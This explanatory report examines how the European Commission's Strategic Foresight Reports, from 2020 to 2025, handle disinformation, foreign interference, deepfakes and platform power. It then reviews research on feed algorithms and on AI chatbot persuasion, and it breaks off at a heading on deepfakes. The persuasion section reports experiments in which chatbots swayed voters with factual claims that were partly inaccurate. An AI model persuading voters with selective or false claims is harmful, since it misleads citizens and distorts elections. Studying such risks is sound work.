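# The European Commission's Strategic Foresight Reports on AI, disinformation and democracy

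## What the Strategic Foresight Reports are and how they are made

The Strategic Foresight Reports are a series in which the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), studies long-term trends and suggests where the EU should act. The Commission published the first in September 2020, six months into the COVID-19 pandemic, and has published four more since. Each report follows one broad theme, such as resilience or the shift to a green economy, across many policy fields. The first is about forty pages long and the latest is sixteen.

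Over the same years, the EU built up its defences against the manipulation of elections and public debate online. The European Democracy Action Plan, a Commission programme of December 2020, covers elections, media freedom and disinformation. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation, governs online intermediaries and places extra duties on the largest platforms and search engines. The European Democracy Shield, a programme of November 2025, covers information integrity, elections and media, and the resilience of society. How much the foresight reports could have contributed to these measures depends partly on how the Commission makes the reports and who has to take notice of them.

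### Foresight and its tools

Forecasters estimate what will happen, while people who practise foresight consider several possible futures and ask how a decision taken today would turn out in each. The European Commission's *Strategic foresight* page defines the purpose of foresight as exploring possible futures and helping to bring about a preferable one, and it explicitly excludes prediction. Economic modelling uses historical data to estimate where a trend is heading. In its first foresight report, the Commission treated modelling and foresight as complementary.

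The Commission has done foresight work for decades. Its first foresight unit, the Cellule de Prospective, dates from the presidency of Jacques Delors (1985–1995). In 2020, the Commission set a new goal of using foresight in all policy fields.

Megatrend analysis examines long-term driving forces, such as an ageing population, that are observable now and likely to have a large influence on the future. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, keeps a list of fourteen megatrends, and officials use it to ask how each one relates to the policy they are working on. For the 2020 report, the Commission asked whether the COVID-19 pandemic was speeding up or slowing down these megatrends. It concluded, for instance, that the pandemic had accelerated "hyperconnectivity", the increasing connection of people and devices.

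The method favours the continuation of existing trends. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and civil society groups, objected in its opinion *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2026) that megatrends are essentially extrapolations. An analyst who relies on them can miss a sudden break. The Committee adopted the opinion by 184 votes to none.

Horizon scanning means searching systematically for early signs of change that could matter later, and then sorting them, since many will come to nothing. The Commission does some of this scanning with the other EU institutions through a joint body called the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS). One sign found in the joint scanning is technology firms' growing interest in neural data, which wearable devices can collect from the nervous system.

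Scenarios are descriptions of plausible futures, which analysts build from interviews, research and modelling. Officials use them mainly to test policies. Training slides from EIPA, the European Institute of Public Administration, call this "wind tunnelling", because officials test a policy under different conditions as engineers test a model aircraft in different air flows. In *Policy Stress-testing*, a British government worksheet, the organisers explain the scenarios and policy options, the participants test the policies against every scenario, and the group then discusses the results.

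This example and its figures are invented. Suppose the EU required large platforms to label political videos made with AI, and wanted the label to appear in most views of those videos.

- **Future A, 2035.** People still watch political video on a handful of large platforms, which account for 90% of views. Most video generators embed a hidden mark that the platforms can read, so the platforms label 80% of the AI-made clips. The rule reaches 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of views.
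- **Future B, 2035.** People have moved to private messaging groups and small services outside the rule. The large platforms account for 30% of views, and because many generators leave no mark, they label only half of the clips. The rule reaches 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of views.

The test shows officials that the rule rests on two assumptions, one about where people watch and one about how well platforms can detect AI-made video. Officials still would not know which future will come, but they might add a measure that depends on neither assumption, such as teaching people to check where a video comes from. They would also know to monitor the large platforms' share of views, because a fall would mean future B is getting closer.

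### Who makes the reports

Vice-President Maroš Šefčovič held political responsibility for foresight in 2020 and, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers* on the first report, chaired a group of commissioners on better regulation and foresight. Glenn Micallef, the Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport, now holds that responsibility. The Secretariat-General, the Commission's central coordinating department, runs the process, and the JRC supplies the methods and much of the research. A network of officials from all the Commission's departments is meant to keep the work consistent.

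The Commission consults outsiders when preparing the reports. Each member state designates a "Minister for the Future". These ministers meet informally at least once a year, and senior national officials prepare the meetings. The Commission also consults other EU institutions through ESPAS, as well as think tanks and scientific advisers, and publishes a call for evidence to which anyone can respond.

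In the 2020 report, the Commission said it would base later editions on full foresight cycles, each of which can take up to a year. Participants in a cycle work out how the present situation came about and how it would develop if nobody acted. They then agree on the future they want, draw up alternative routes to it, choose among them and settle on indicators so they can correct course on the way.

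The series has five editions so far. None appeared in 2024, the year of the European elections, as Damen (2025) noted in *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* for the European Parliament's research service. Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, lists a 2026 edition as "in preparation" in its entry *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*.

| Date | Theme | JRC study behind it |
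|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2020 | Resilience after the first shock of COVID-19 | None listed |
| 8 September 2021 | The EU's capacity and freedom to act | Open strategic autonomy, to 2040 and beyond |
| 29 June 2022 | The green and digital transitions in a new geopolitical setting | The same two transitions, to 2050 |
| 6 July 2023 | Sustainability, well-being and open strategic autonomy | Social and economic choices on the way to 2050 |
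| 9 September 2025 | "Resilience 2.0", a more anticipatory form of resilience | None |

The JRC's overview, the European Commission's *Strategic Foresight Reports*, describes the methods used. For 2021, the researchers wrote scenarios of the EU's global standing in 2040 and ran a Delphi survey, a structured consultation in which experts rated and ranked the issues that might matter. The study's subject was "open strategic autonomy", the EU's phrase for being able to act on its own while staying open to trade. For 2022, they used backcasting, taking the goals of the European Green Deal, the EU's climate programme, as given and reasoning backwards to what would have to happen first. More than 200 people took part in the workshops and discussions. The 2023 study contains four scenarios of a climate-neutral EU in 2050, with a path towards each. According to the Commission's own account of that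 edition, carried by the news site EUbusiness, the Commission also consulted EU agencies and member states.

None of these studies had elections, media or disinformation as its main subject, so anything the 2021 to 2023 editions contain on those topics probably did not come from scenarios designed to explore them.

The 2025 edition is based on less foresight work. The European Commission called its *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025) "transitional" and left the full range of methods to the editions from 2026 onwards. Its officials relied on existing EU strategies, the reports that Enrico Letta, Mario Draghi and Sauli Niinistö had written for the EU institutions, earlier foresight reports, and the usual consultations. Damen found that the result reads "more like a political agenda" than a foresight analysis. The European Economic and Social Committee asked the Commission to present a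 small set of divergent scenarios and to document how it had identified and challenged its assumptions and tested its proposals. Without such a record, outsiders cannot tell whether a recommendation resulted from the foresight exercise or had been decided beforehand.

### What the reports feed, and whom they bind

The Commission wants the reports to influence, among other things, the State of the Union address, which its president gives to the European Parliament each September, and the annual work programme, which lists the initiatives the Commission plans for the coming year. Officials who answered questions on the European Commission's *2021 Strategic Foresight Report* said the reports help the president draw up the work programme. The programme is more important than the address because in most fields only the Commission can propose EU laws.

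The Commission published the 2025 edition on 9 September, one day before the State of the Union address, so only a draft of the report could have informed the speech. A match between a foresight report and a later work programme proves little by itself, because the same commissioners adopt both. Damen observed that the eight areas of action in the 2025 edition echo the political guidelines with which the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, began her second term. In that case, the political programme influenced the foresight report.

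The third intended use is in impact assessments, the studies in which the Commission compares policy options and their likely effects before it proposes a major law. For this use, foresight as a method matters more than the annual reports. In November 2021, the Commission issued revised Better Regulation guidelines, its internal rules for preparing laws, which promote the use of foresight (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2022). The accompanying handbook, the European Commission's *Better regulation toolbox*, lists strategic foresight as number 20 of its 69 tools. Anghel (2024), in a briefing for the Parliament, pointed out that foresight is useful both in assessing a law beforehand and in evaluating it afterwards. In its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), the Commission announced that new initiatives will follow a "revamped" Better Regulation framework.

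Legally, each foresight report is a communication, a document in which the Commission sets out its views and intentions. A communication lacks the binding force that the EU treaties give to regulations, directives and decisions, so neither the Commission nor any government, company or court has to act on a foresight report. The Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, do not usually take a position on the reports.

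Legal form only partly explains why it is hard to hold the Commission to its foresight reports, because the European Commission's *On the European democracy action plan* (2020) is also a communication. The plan's commitments are more specific. It announced particular steps, including a proposal for a law on political advertising, that Parliament and journalists could check. The foresight reports contain broad "areas of action", and it is much harder to establish that the Commission has failed to deliver one of those.

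### Disinformation, FIMI, deepfakes and platform power

EU institutions use several terms for false or manipulative material online, and the differences matter in practice. In the Action Plan, the European Commission defined disinformation as false or misleading content that is spread to deceive or for economic or political gain, and that may cause public harm. Misinformation is also false or misleading, but the person who shares it means no harm. For example, a man who makes up a COVID-19 cure to sell pills is spreading disinformation, while a customer who recommends the pills to her sister in good faith is spreading misinformation. Neither is necessarily breaking the law. In a press release from the pandemic, the basis for India Education Diary's *EU strengthens action to tackle disinformation*, the Commission insisted on separating illegal content from content that is harmful but legal.

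Foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) is a newer term from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. In a note to the European Parliament, the EEAS (2021) proposed to define it as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens, or could threaten, values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. Those responsible may be foreign states or non-state actors, or proxies they covertly finance and control. The glossary of the EEAS's *Report on FIMI Threats* (2026) still has the same core wording.

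The definition of FIMI does not require the content to be false. Suppose a local newspaper correctly reports that a hospital will close. A week before an election, a foreign intelligence service creates 500 fake accounts that pose as angry residents and uses them to post the article thousands of times. The article is true, so it is not disinformation, but the operation is FIMI because it is coordinated, uses false identities and is run by a foreign actor. If a local candidate instead invented the closure and posted the story under his own name, that would be disinformation but not FIMI, because no foreign actor would be involved.

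The behavioural definition is attractive to a public authority because it lets the authority act against a network of fake accounts without ruling on whether a political statement is true. But the burden of proof is heavier. While anyone can compare an article with the facts, showing who controls 500 accounts takes technical evidence, much of which only the platforms hold.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events, and that would falsely appear authentic. The definition does not depend on the content's purpose, so it covers a fabricated recording of a minister taking a bribe and may also cover a harmless film scene with an actor digitally made to look younger. It does not cover a fake news article written by a chatbot, because it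 leaves out text, or a genuine video that someone has slowed down without AI to make a politician seem drunk.

EU law does not define "platform power", a phrase for the influence of a few large online companies over markets, politics and what people see. Legislators needed something they could measure, so they chose size in the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. User counts measure reach reasonably well, but they are much less informative about how a company ranks political posts or what its owner does with the influence.

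## Disinformation and platforms in the reports of 2020 to 2023

All four foresight reports that the Commission published between 2020 and 2023 discuss disinformation. The first three each contain no more than two short paragraphs on it, and none of them uses the word "deepfake". From 2021 the Commission blamed online platforms for spreading disinformation, and from 2023 it also blamed generative AI.

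### 2020: the "infodemic"

The European Commission's *2020 Strategic Foresight Report* divides resilience into four dimensions: social and economic, geopolitical, green, and digital. Its main passage on disinformation is in the geopolitical part, shortly after a warning about hostile foreign takeovers of European companies. The Commission wrote that the pandemic had accelerated "attacks from authoritarian regimes against democratic systems via misleading narratives", but did not name the regimes.

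Nearly all the detail in the 2020 report's passage on disinformation concerns COVID-19. The European Commission warned that conspiracy theories and vaccine hesitancy were putting lives at risk, and gave one example, a hoax linking the virus to 5G mobile networks and implanted chips. It used "infodemic" to describe many human and non-human sources spreading unreliable news at the same time. The mention of non-human sources, such as automated accounts, is the closest the report comes to discussing AI-enabled disinformation.

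The Commission described infodemics as both a cause and a consequence of distrust in governments and the media. People who distrust the health ministry are more likely to believe a rumour about a vaccine, and the rumour gives them another reason to distrust the ministry. If that is right, deleting false posts is not enough, and people also need good reason to trust their institutions and newspapers. The Commission did not draw this conclusion. It pointed to the EU's existing work against disinformation and to the "upcoming" European Democracy Action Plan. In a footnote about jobs, it observed that the pandemic had hit the media sector hard and that the media are important for democracy, but it did not connect struggling newsrooms with the spread of rumours.

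The passage offers little foresight. It describes a crisis already under way, and its source for the threat to democracy is a policy paper on COVID-19 disinformation that the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief had issued that June.

In the digital part, the European Commission warned that "hybrid" attacks, which combine means such as hacking, disinformation and economic pressure, threaten democracy as well as cybersecurity. Its examples all concern computer security: attacks on supercomputers, hospitals and banks, and the theft of medical research. One sentence mentions a risk to elections, but it cites a study of cyber risk by the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the financial system.

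The Commission did not discuss the power of platforms over public debate. It expected the "platform economy" to change jobs, and it wanted to avoid data monopolies. It also called for general rules on AI, so that people would trust the technology enough to use it. It came closest to discussing how platforms compete for users when it suggested that foresight could study "the artificial soliciting of human attention". The next editions did not take up this suggestion; the Commission had already chosen other subjects for its next foresight exercises.

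### What the resilience dashboards measured

In the same report, the European Commission proposed "resilience dashboards", tables of indicators that show each member state's vulnerabilities and strengths. For each indicator, the JRC pooled the available figures for all countries since 2007 and calculated their mean and standard deviation, a measure of their spread. A country got a yellow cell if its latest figure was at least one standard deviation worse than the mean, a blue cell if it was at least one standard deviation better, and a light blue cell if it was in between.

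None of the indicators the Commission described measured disinformation. The prototype for the geopolitical dimension covered only the supply of raw materials, even though the warning about authoritarian regimes is in the geopolitical part of the report. The Commission based the digital prototype mainly on its Digital Economy and Society Index, which covers matters such as digital skills and online public services, and added teleworking and e-health because of the pandemic. It listed subjects it might add later, including trade, security and the skills needed for AI, but not disinformation or trust in the media.

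An indicator of disinformation would have been hard to build, because the method needs comparable figures from every member state, preferably over many years. Where the JRC had data for a single year, it could only compare countries with one another. In a hypothetical survey, 60% of people in a member state, on average, say they see false political stories every week, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A country at 55% would get a light blue cell, the colour for an ordinary result, even though more than half of its people report seeing such stories weekly. Only countries at 68% or above would get a yellow cell. Officials could use the dashboard to find the worst-affected countries, but not to judge whether the EU as a whole had a serious problem.

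The Commission held a public consultation on draft dashboards until the end of September 2021. By then it was presenting them mainly as a step towards measuring well-being "beyond GDP" and a way to assess Europe's recovery from the pandemic.

### 2021: "a new type of information warfare"

The 2021 edition gave democracy a more prominent place, making pressure on democratic governance and values one of four global trends, alongside environmental change, digital hyperconnectivity, and shifts in the global order and population. It cited the American organisation Freedom House, which had counted fifteen consecutive years of decline in political rights and civil liberties worldwide. It also cited V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, which found that 34% of the world's people lived in countries where democratic governance was declining and 4% in countries that were becoming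 more democratic. These figures do not measure how much disinformation had contributed to the decline.

The Commission predicted that large-scale disinformation campaigns "powered by new tools and online platforms" would lead to "a new type of information warfare". It had previously blamed only authoritarian regimes, but now listed countries, organised crime groups, businesses and individuals as culprits, and mentioned competitive advantage as a motive. The Commission's paragraph cites no source, gives no example and doesn't name the "new tools". In 2021 these could have been networks of automated accounts, advertising targeted with personal data, or deepfakes. Each might need a different response, such as removing the accounts, restricting the use of the data or labelling the videos, so policymakers could do little with the warning.

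The link between disinformation and hyperconnectivity is just as loose. The European Commission expected the number of connected devices to grow from 30.4 billion in 2020 to perhaps 200 billion in 2030, and it inferred a greater risk of cyberattacks, network failures and data theft, but it did not mention disinformation there. The device count would be weak evidence for the link anyway, because 200 billion devices is more than 23 for every person expected to be alive in 2030, so most would have to be sensors, machines and appliances rather than screens on which people follow politics. To connect the two trends, the Commission would have had to explain how platforms earn money from attention and decide which posts to show, but it mentioned platforms only as something that "powered" disinformation.

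The most direct response to disinformation among the ten areas for action is in the one on resilient institutions. The Commission wrote that countering disinformation would depend on "common frameworks and practices" and on partnerships with public and private bodies around the world, together with free elections and media freedom. Under security and defence, it proposed helping member states respond to hybrid threats. The area on AI is about catching up with the United States and China while keeping the technology trustworthy, and does not cover manipulated content.

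None of this is a new measure. The Commission did not mention the European Democracy Action Plan or its proposal for the DSA, both then nine months old. It missed an opportunity to test both policies against the JRC's 2040 scenarios.

The Commission said even less about disinformation when it summarised the report for the public. In its questions and answers, it left disinformation out of both the trend on democracy and the area on institutions. On its summary page, it kept the sentence about information warfare but replaced "disinformation" with "misinformation". That word fits poorly there because, by the Commission's own definitions, people who spread misinformation mean no harm.

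### 2022: a single passage

The European Commission's *2022 Strategic Foresight Report* is about how digital technology can help the EU become climate-neutral, and where the green and digital transitions conflict. Disinformation appears once, in a paragraph on the geopolitics of technology, where the Commission wrote of "growing concerns about links between malicious cyber activities and disinformation". It gave no example, but one such link is the "hack and leak", in which intruders steal a campaign's emails and publish them, sometimes with forgeries mixed in.

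To show why this mattered, the Commission cited V-Dem's finding that the average level of democracy in the world had fallen back to where it was in 1989. This average is weighted by population, so a decline in India, with about 1.4 billion people, moves it roughly three times as much as an equal decline across the EU. It fairly measures how the average person in the world is governed, but it is a poor guide to the risks facing European elections.

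None of the ten areas for action deals with disinformation. The cybersecurity area is about protecting data and infrastructure. Elsewhere, the European Commission suggested using AI to help citizens take part in policymaking. Platforms appear mostly as useful tools for sharing cars or selling local food, and as consumers of electricity.

The Commission published its report on the green and digital transitions on 29 June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The report covers the war's effects on energy, food and raw materials at length, but it does not mention the EU's March ban on broadcasts by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, or the stronger Code of Practice on Disinformation that large platforms signed on 16 June. A report on this subject need not cover elections, but disinformation was relevant to the Commission's argument that the transitions would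 fail unless people considered them fair. False stories about heat pumps or electric cars could damage public acceptance, a risk the Commission did not discuss.

### 2023: narratives, cohesion and generative AI

The European Commission's *2023 Strategic Foresight Report* (2023) discusses democracy as part of its argument about sustainability. In a factsheet on the report, the Commission listed "threats to democracy" and "eroding social cohesion" among the main challenges, and explained that weaker cohesion would threaten trust in governments and the viability of the transitions. Here the Commission started with divisions inside European societies, whereas in 2020 it had started with hostile regimes. Accordingly, one of the report's ten areas for action is to strengthen democracy by making fairness between generations central to policymaking. That might make people more willing to support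 costly climate policies, but it would do little to counter foreign networks of fake accounts.

Foreign manipulation comes up separately, in a passage on the "battle of narratives" between world powers. The Commission observed that two thirds of the world's population lived in states that were neutral on Russia's war or leaned towards Russia. It attributed this partly to propaganda, misinformation and disinformation, "increasingly amplified by social media and misleading uses of generative artificial intelligence". It was thinking mainly of audiences outside the EU, and its response was directed there too. It expected the contest to become a "battle of offers", in which the EU would compete through Global Gateway, its programme of infrastructure investment abroad.

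The statistic only weakly supports the explanation, because it counts the populations of states by their governments' positions and does not measure what people believe. India and China, neither of which has imposed sanctions on Russia, account for more than half of the two thirds, and both governments have had other reasons for their stance, including trade in energy and arms. Generative AI can hardly have contributed, since the figures come from a 2022 analysis by the Economist Intelligence Unit, and ChatGPT, which brought the technology to a mass audience, came out only on 30 November of that year. The Commission may well have been right about where things were heading, but it offered no evidence for its claim about AI.

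### The European Democracy Action Plan

The 2020 foresight report cannot have prompted the European Democracy Action Plan, because Ursula von der Leyen had promised the plan in July 2019, in the political guidelines she presented before the Parliament elected her Commission president. She said then that it would include legislation on the transparency of paid political advertising. In January 2020, the Commission scheduled the plan for the end of that year in its work programme, and in July it opened a public consultation. The foresight report followed on 9 September, and the Commission adopted the plan on 3 December.

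The report could in theory still have influenced the details during those last twelve weeks, but there is little sign of it in the texts. The foresight report contains nothing about political advertising, lawsuits against journalists or the Code of Practice, which are central to the plan. Their main common ground is the experience of the pandemic, and the Commission had already drawn lessons from that in its June policy paper. The Commission's assessment of the original Code of Practice on Disinformation, published on 10 September 2020, one day after the foresight report, is much more likely to have shaped the plan. The Code was a voluntary agreement that platforms and advertisers had begun to sign in 2018. The assessment found that platforms applied it inconsistently, lacked common definitions and left some forms of manipulation uncovered. The plan announced a stronger Code to correct these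 faults.

The plan's main measures fall into three strands.

| Strand | Main measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | A law on the transparency of political advertising | Proposal in November 2021, law in March 2024; most rules apply from October 2025 |
| Media | Protection for journalists | Non-binding recommendation on their safety in September 2021 |
| Media | Action against abusive lawsuits that aim to silence critics | Proposal in April 2022, directive in April 2024; deadline for national laws in May 2026 |
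| Disinformation | A stronger Code of Practice | Commission guidance in May 2021, new Code in June 2022 |

The new Code had 34 signatories at its launch and contains 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures. Signatories undertake, for example, to stop advertising money from reaching people who spread disinformation, to act against fake accounts and to give researchers more data. They also agreed on a list of manipulative practices to combat, including malicious deepfakes. The Commission's policy officials and the platforms were therefore dealing with deepfakes while the foresight reports did not mention them. The Code's weakness was that companies could leave it, as Twitter did in May 2023. The Code later gained a formal role under the DSA.

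The political advertising law requires each advert to carry a label and direct viewers to a notice stating who paid, how much, and which election or vote it concerns. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only with their explicit consent, and may not profile them by characteristics such as ethnic origin or political opinion. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy such adverts. The Commission had wanted the rules in force before the European elections of June 2024, but most of them took effect only afterwards.

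The law also had an unintended result. Google announced in November 2024, and Meta in July 2025, that they would stop selling political adverts in the EU, complaining that the rules were unworkable or too uncertain. Voters on those services now have few political adverts to inspect. Campaigns can still reach people through ordinary posts, which the law does not cover, or through secret payments to influencers, which are covered but hard to detect.

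The directive on abusive lawsuits lets courts dismiss clearly unfounded claims early and make the claimant pay the costs. It applies only to civil cases with a cross-border element, so it may not cover a local politician's lawsuit against a local newspaper unless national law goes further.

The plan did not include the European Media Freedom Act, the best-known media measure of these years. The EU adopted the act in April 2024, and most of it has applied since August 2025. It protects the editorial independence of public broadcasters, restricts the use of spyware against journalists and requires media companies to disclose who owns them. The largest platforms must also normally warn a recognised media outlet before removing its content and give it 24 hours to reply. Von der Leyen announced the law in her State of the Union address on 15 September 2021, a week after the Commission called for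 the protection of media freedom in its foresight report. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, had already raised the idea with members of the Parliament that April, so it predates the report, although the timing of the announcement suggests a connection.

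## The 2025 report on deepfakes, algorithms and foreign interference

The European Commission returned to resilience in its report of 9 September 2025 (COM(2025) 484). In 2020 it had defined resilience as the ability to withstand shocks and to change in a sustainable, fair and democratic way. Now it wanted the EU to move beyond a "mainly reactive approach" to "resilience 2.0", which means anticipating threats and preparing for several possible futures.

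An election authority that anticipates threats agrees in advance who will check a fake recording of a candidate, who will contact the platforms and who will inform voters, while a reactive one starts looking for help once the recording is circulating. The Commission gave no example of this kind. It described a secure, democratic and prosperous EU in 2040 and listed eight areas for action to get there. Threats to democracy are one of the four challenges it considered specific to the EU.

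### From personalised feeds to deepfakes

The passage "Our democracy and fundamental values under threat" opens by listing pressures such as attacks on civil society, spyware, foreign information manipulation and electoral interference. The European Commission concedes that some are old but argues that their scale and openness have grown. Its explanation mostly concerns online platforms.

The Commission began with personalised feeds, arguing that when an algorithm selects news for each person, people have fewer facts in common and less "shared space" for debate. As evidence, it cited the European Parliament's 2024 youth survey, in which 42% of Europeans aged 16 to 30 relied mainly on TikTok, Instagram or YouTube for news, compared with 39% for television. The survey measured where young people look for news, but not whether their feeds contain different facts, and two TikTok users may well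 see the same clip from a public broadcaster.

The Commission then stated that social media is "deepening ideological echo chambers and driving polarisation" because algorithms favour divisive content. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views they already hold. The Commission's claim has no footnote. The next sentence says that a political gap seems to be opening between young women and young men, but its footnote cites a working paper on the difference between men's and women's carbon footprints.

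The Commission then warned of "a new global oligarchy", in which a few "tech billionaires" increasingly influence politics. It cited no source and named nobody. An obvious candidate is Elon Musk, the owner of X, who held a live conversation on the platform with Alice Weidel, a leader of the far-right party Alternative for Germany, six weeks before the German election of February 2025. The report's only figure on the dominance of technology companies is that three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control around 70% of the EU's cloud infrastructure. That is a serious economic dependency, but renting out servers does not let a company decide which political posts people see.

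Last, the Commission says that manipulators who use deepfakes or AI-written false news are "already capable of" swaying elections and undermining governments, public trust and markets. As examples, it cites foreign interference and the misuse of social media in recent elections "in some Member States", which it does not name. Romania's annulled 2024 presidential election is presumably one of these elections. The report refers readers to Box 4 for more on the claim, but that box contains nothing about deepfakes.

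Elsewhere in the report, the Commission did cite research to support its claim that climate policies are increasingly subject to disinformation. Its source was a systematic review by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body.

The report also included some reassuring figures. In the spring 2025 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion poll, 52% of Europeans tended to trust the EU, the highest share since 2007. Among those aged 15 to 24, the share was 59%. The Commission presented these figures as "trust in governments", but both measure trust in the EU. Another figure, that 41% of Europeans consider democracy and governance the most crucial area for resilience, comes from an analysis of stories that people chose to share through an initiative called #OurFutures, so it is weak evidence about Europeans in general.

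### Neural data and the proposed remedies

The report's four boxes present signals from the EU institutions' joint horizon scanning. Box 4, "a penny for your thoughts", is about possible political uses of neural data. The European Commission reasoned that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can already take emotions into account, and that algorithms can predict which content will "superspread". Anyone who combined these abilities with neural data might steer the political behaviour of individuals and societies. The Commission suggested a debate on extending privacy rights to such data.

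For this to happen, many people would have to wear devices that record useful signals from the nervous system, and software would have to infer their state of mind reliably. A political actor would need access to the results, and messages adapted to those results would have to work better than ordinary ones. Most smartwatches measure pulse and movement, which reveal little about political opinions. The box also omits that, since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A foresight report can reasonably include such a speculative danger, but the box is not evidence of what deepfakes can already do.

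The remedies are in key area 7, "Strengthening the foundations of democracy as a common good". The Commission wanted schools to teach media literacy and wanted support for independent media and for spaces where people can deliberate outside their "information bubbles". It also proposed protecting young people from the harms of social media, working more closely with civil society and strengthening the "toolbox" against foreign manipulation.

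These remedies address only some of the problems the Commission identified. It blamed algorithms for favouring divisive content but proposed no change to how platforms rank posts, and it had no remedy for the political influence of billionaires. The most relevant idea is in the area on technology, where the Commission wrote of technology systems in general that the EU must be able to influence "what goals they optimise for". Ranking posts by whether readers later found them worthwhile, rather than by clicks and replies, would apply that idea to feeds, but the Commission did not make the connection.

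The 2025 report treated frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mainly as a matter of competitiveness and security. It said Europe should be able to develop such models safely and assess the risks of misuse, malfunction and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Citing an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, it called AI a "force multiplier" that puts advanced bioweapons and cyber capabilities within reach of more people. It listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, with solar geoengineering among "controversial" technologies that call for precaution. It also praised the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers. The report's passage on democracy does not mention the code, although one of the code's four main risks is "harmful manipulation", which includes using a model to distort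 the beliefs of large populations.

### Do feed algorithms drive polarisation?

There is good evidence that the algorithm on X favours divisive posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 users in February 2023, when X was still called Twitter. It compared the posts the algorithm chose for each user with a chronological feed of the newest posts from the accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of those chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%.

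Posts like these seem to affect how people feel about their opponents. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 American users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Some participants saw fewer posts expressing contempt for the other party or for democratic norms, and others saw more. Those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared this with roughly three years of ordinary change in the United States.

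Experiments that switch a whole algorithm on or off have found smaller effects. In 2020, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023) reports that the change did not significantly affect polarisation, but that participants saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

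Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. They found no significant effect on polarisation either, but people who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on matters such as policy priorities and the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts continued to appear in the chronological feed.

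The Commission was therefore right that algorithms can favour divisive content, but the claim that they are "driving polarisation" goes beyond the evidence. The experiments may miss slow effects, because they compare individuals over days or months, while politicians and journalists have spent years adapting to what the algorithms promote. All four studies also took place in the United States, where two parties dominate. The shift on X is better evidence for the Commission's unsourced warning about platform owners, because it shows that a company's ranking system can move opinion in one political direction, whether or not anyone intended it.

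*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2025), by Hartmann, Wang, Pohlmann and colleagues, covers 129 studies whose findings varied with their methods. Researchers who analysed networks of online contacts tended to find echo chambers, while those who looked at everything people read and watched, or surveyed them, tended not to. The findings can differ because someone who follows only like-minded accounts on X may still watch the evening news.

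### Can AI persuade voters?

Conversations with AI can change people's political opinions, and some of the best evidence comes from an EU member state. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates in a national election. In the 2024 US experiment, which had 2,306 participants, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In the experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), the effect on opposition voters was about ten points. The chatbots persuaded mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of it inaccurate, and those supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

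A larger British experiment suggests why accuracy suffers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

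Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk with a chatbot, but most voters will not seek out a conversation with the other side's campaign. In a hypothetical country of 10 million voters, if 2% talked with a campaign's chatbot and 5% of those changed their vote, 10,000 votes would change. That is 0.1% of the total, which would matter only in a very close race. Chen, Kalla, Le and colleagues (2025) accounted for the difficulty of reaching voters in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning, but found ordinary campaigning much easier to scale up.

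The limit on reach would largely disappear if a company built a political slant into an assistant that millions of people already use. This would combine AI persuasion with platform power, and it is a more immediate danger than neural data. The Commission discussed "AI-generated fake news" but overlooked persuasive conversation, even though a chatbot can mislead a voter by selectively presenting true statements.

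### Have deepfakes affected elections?

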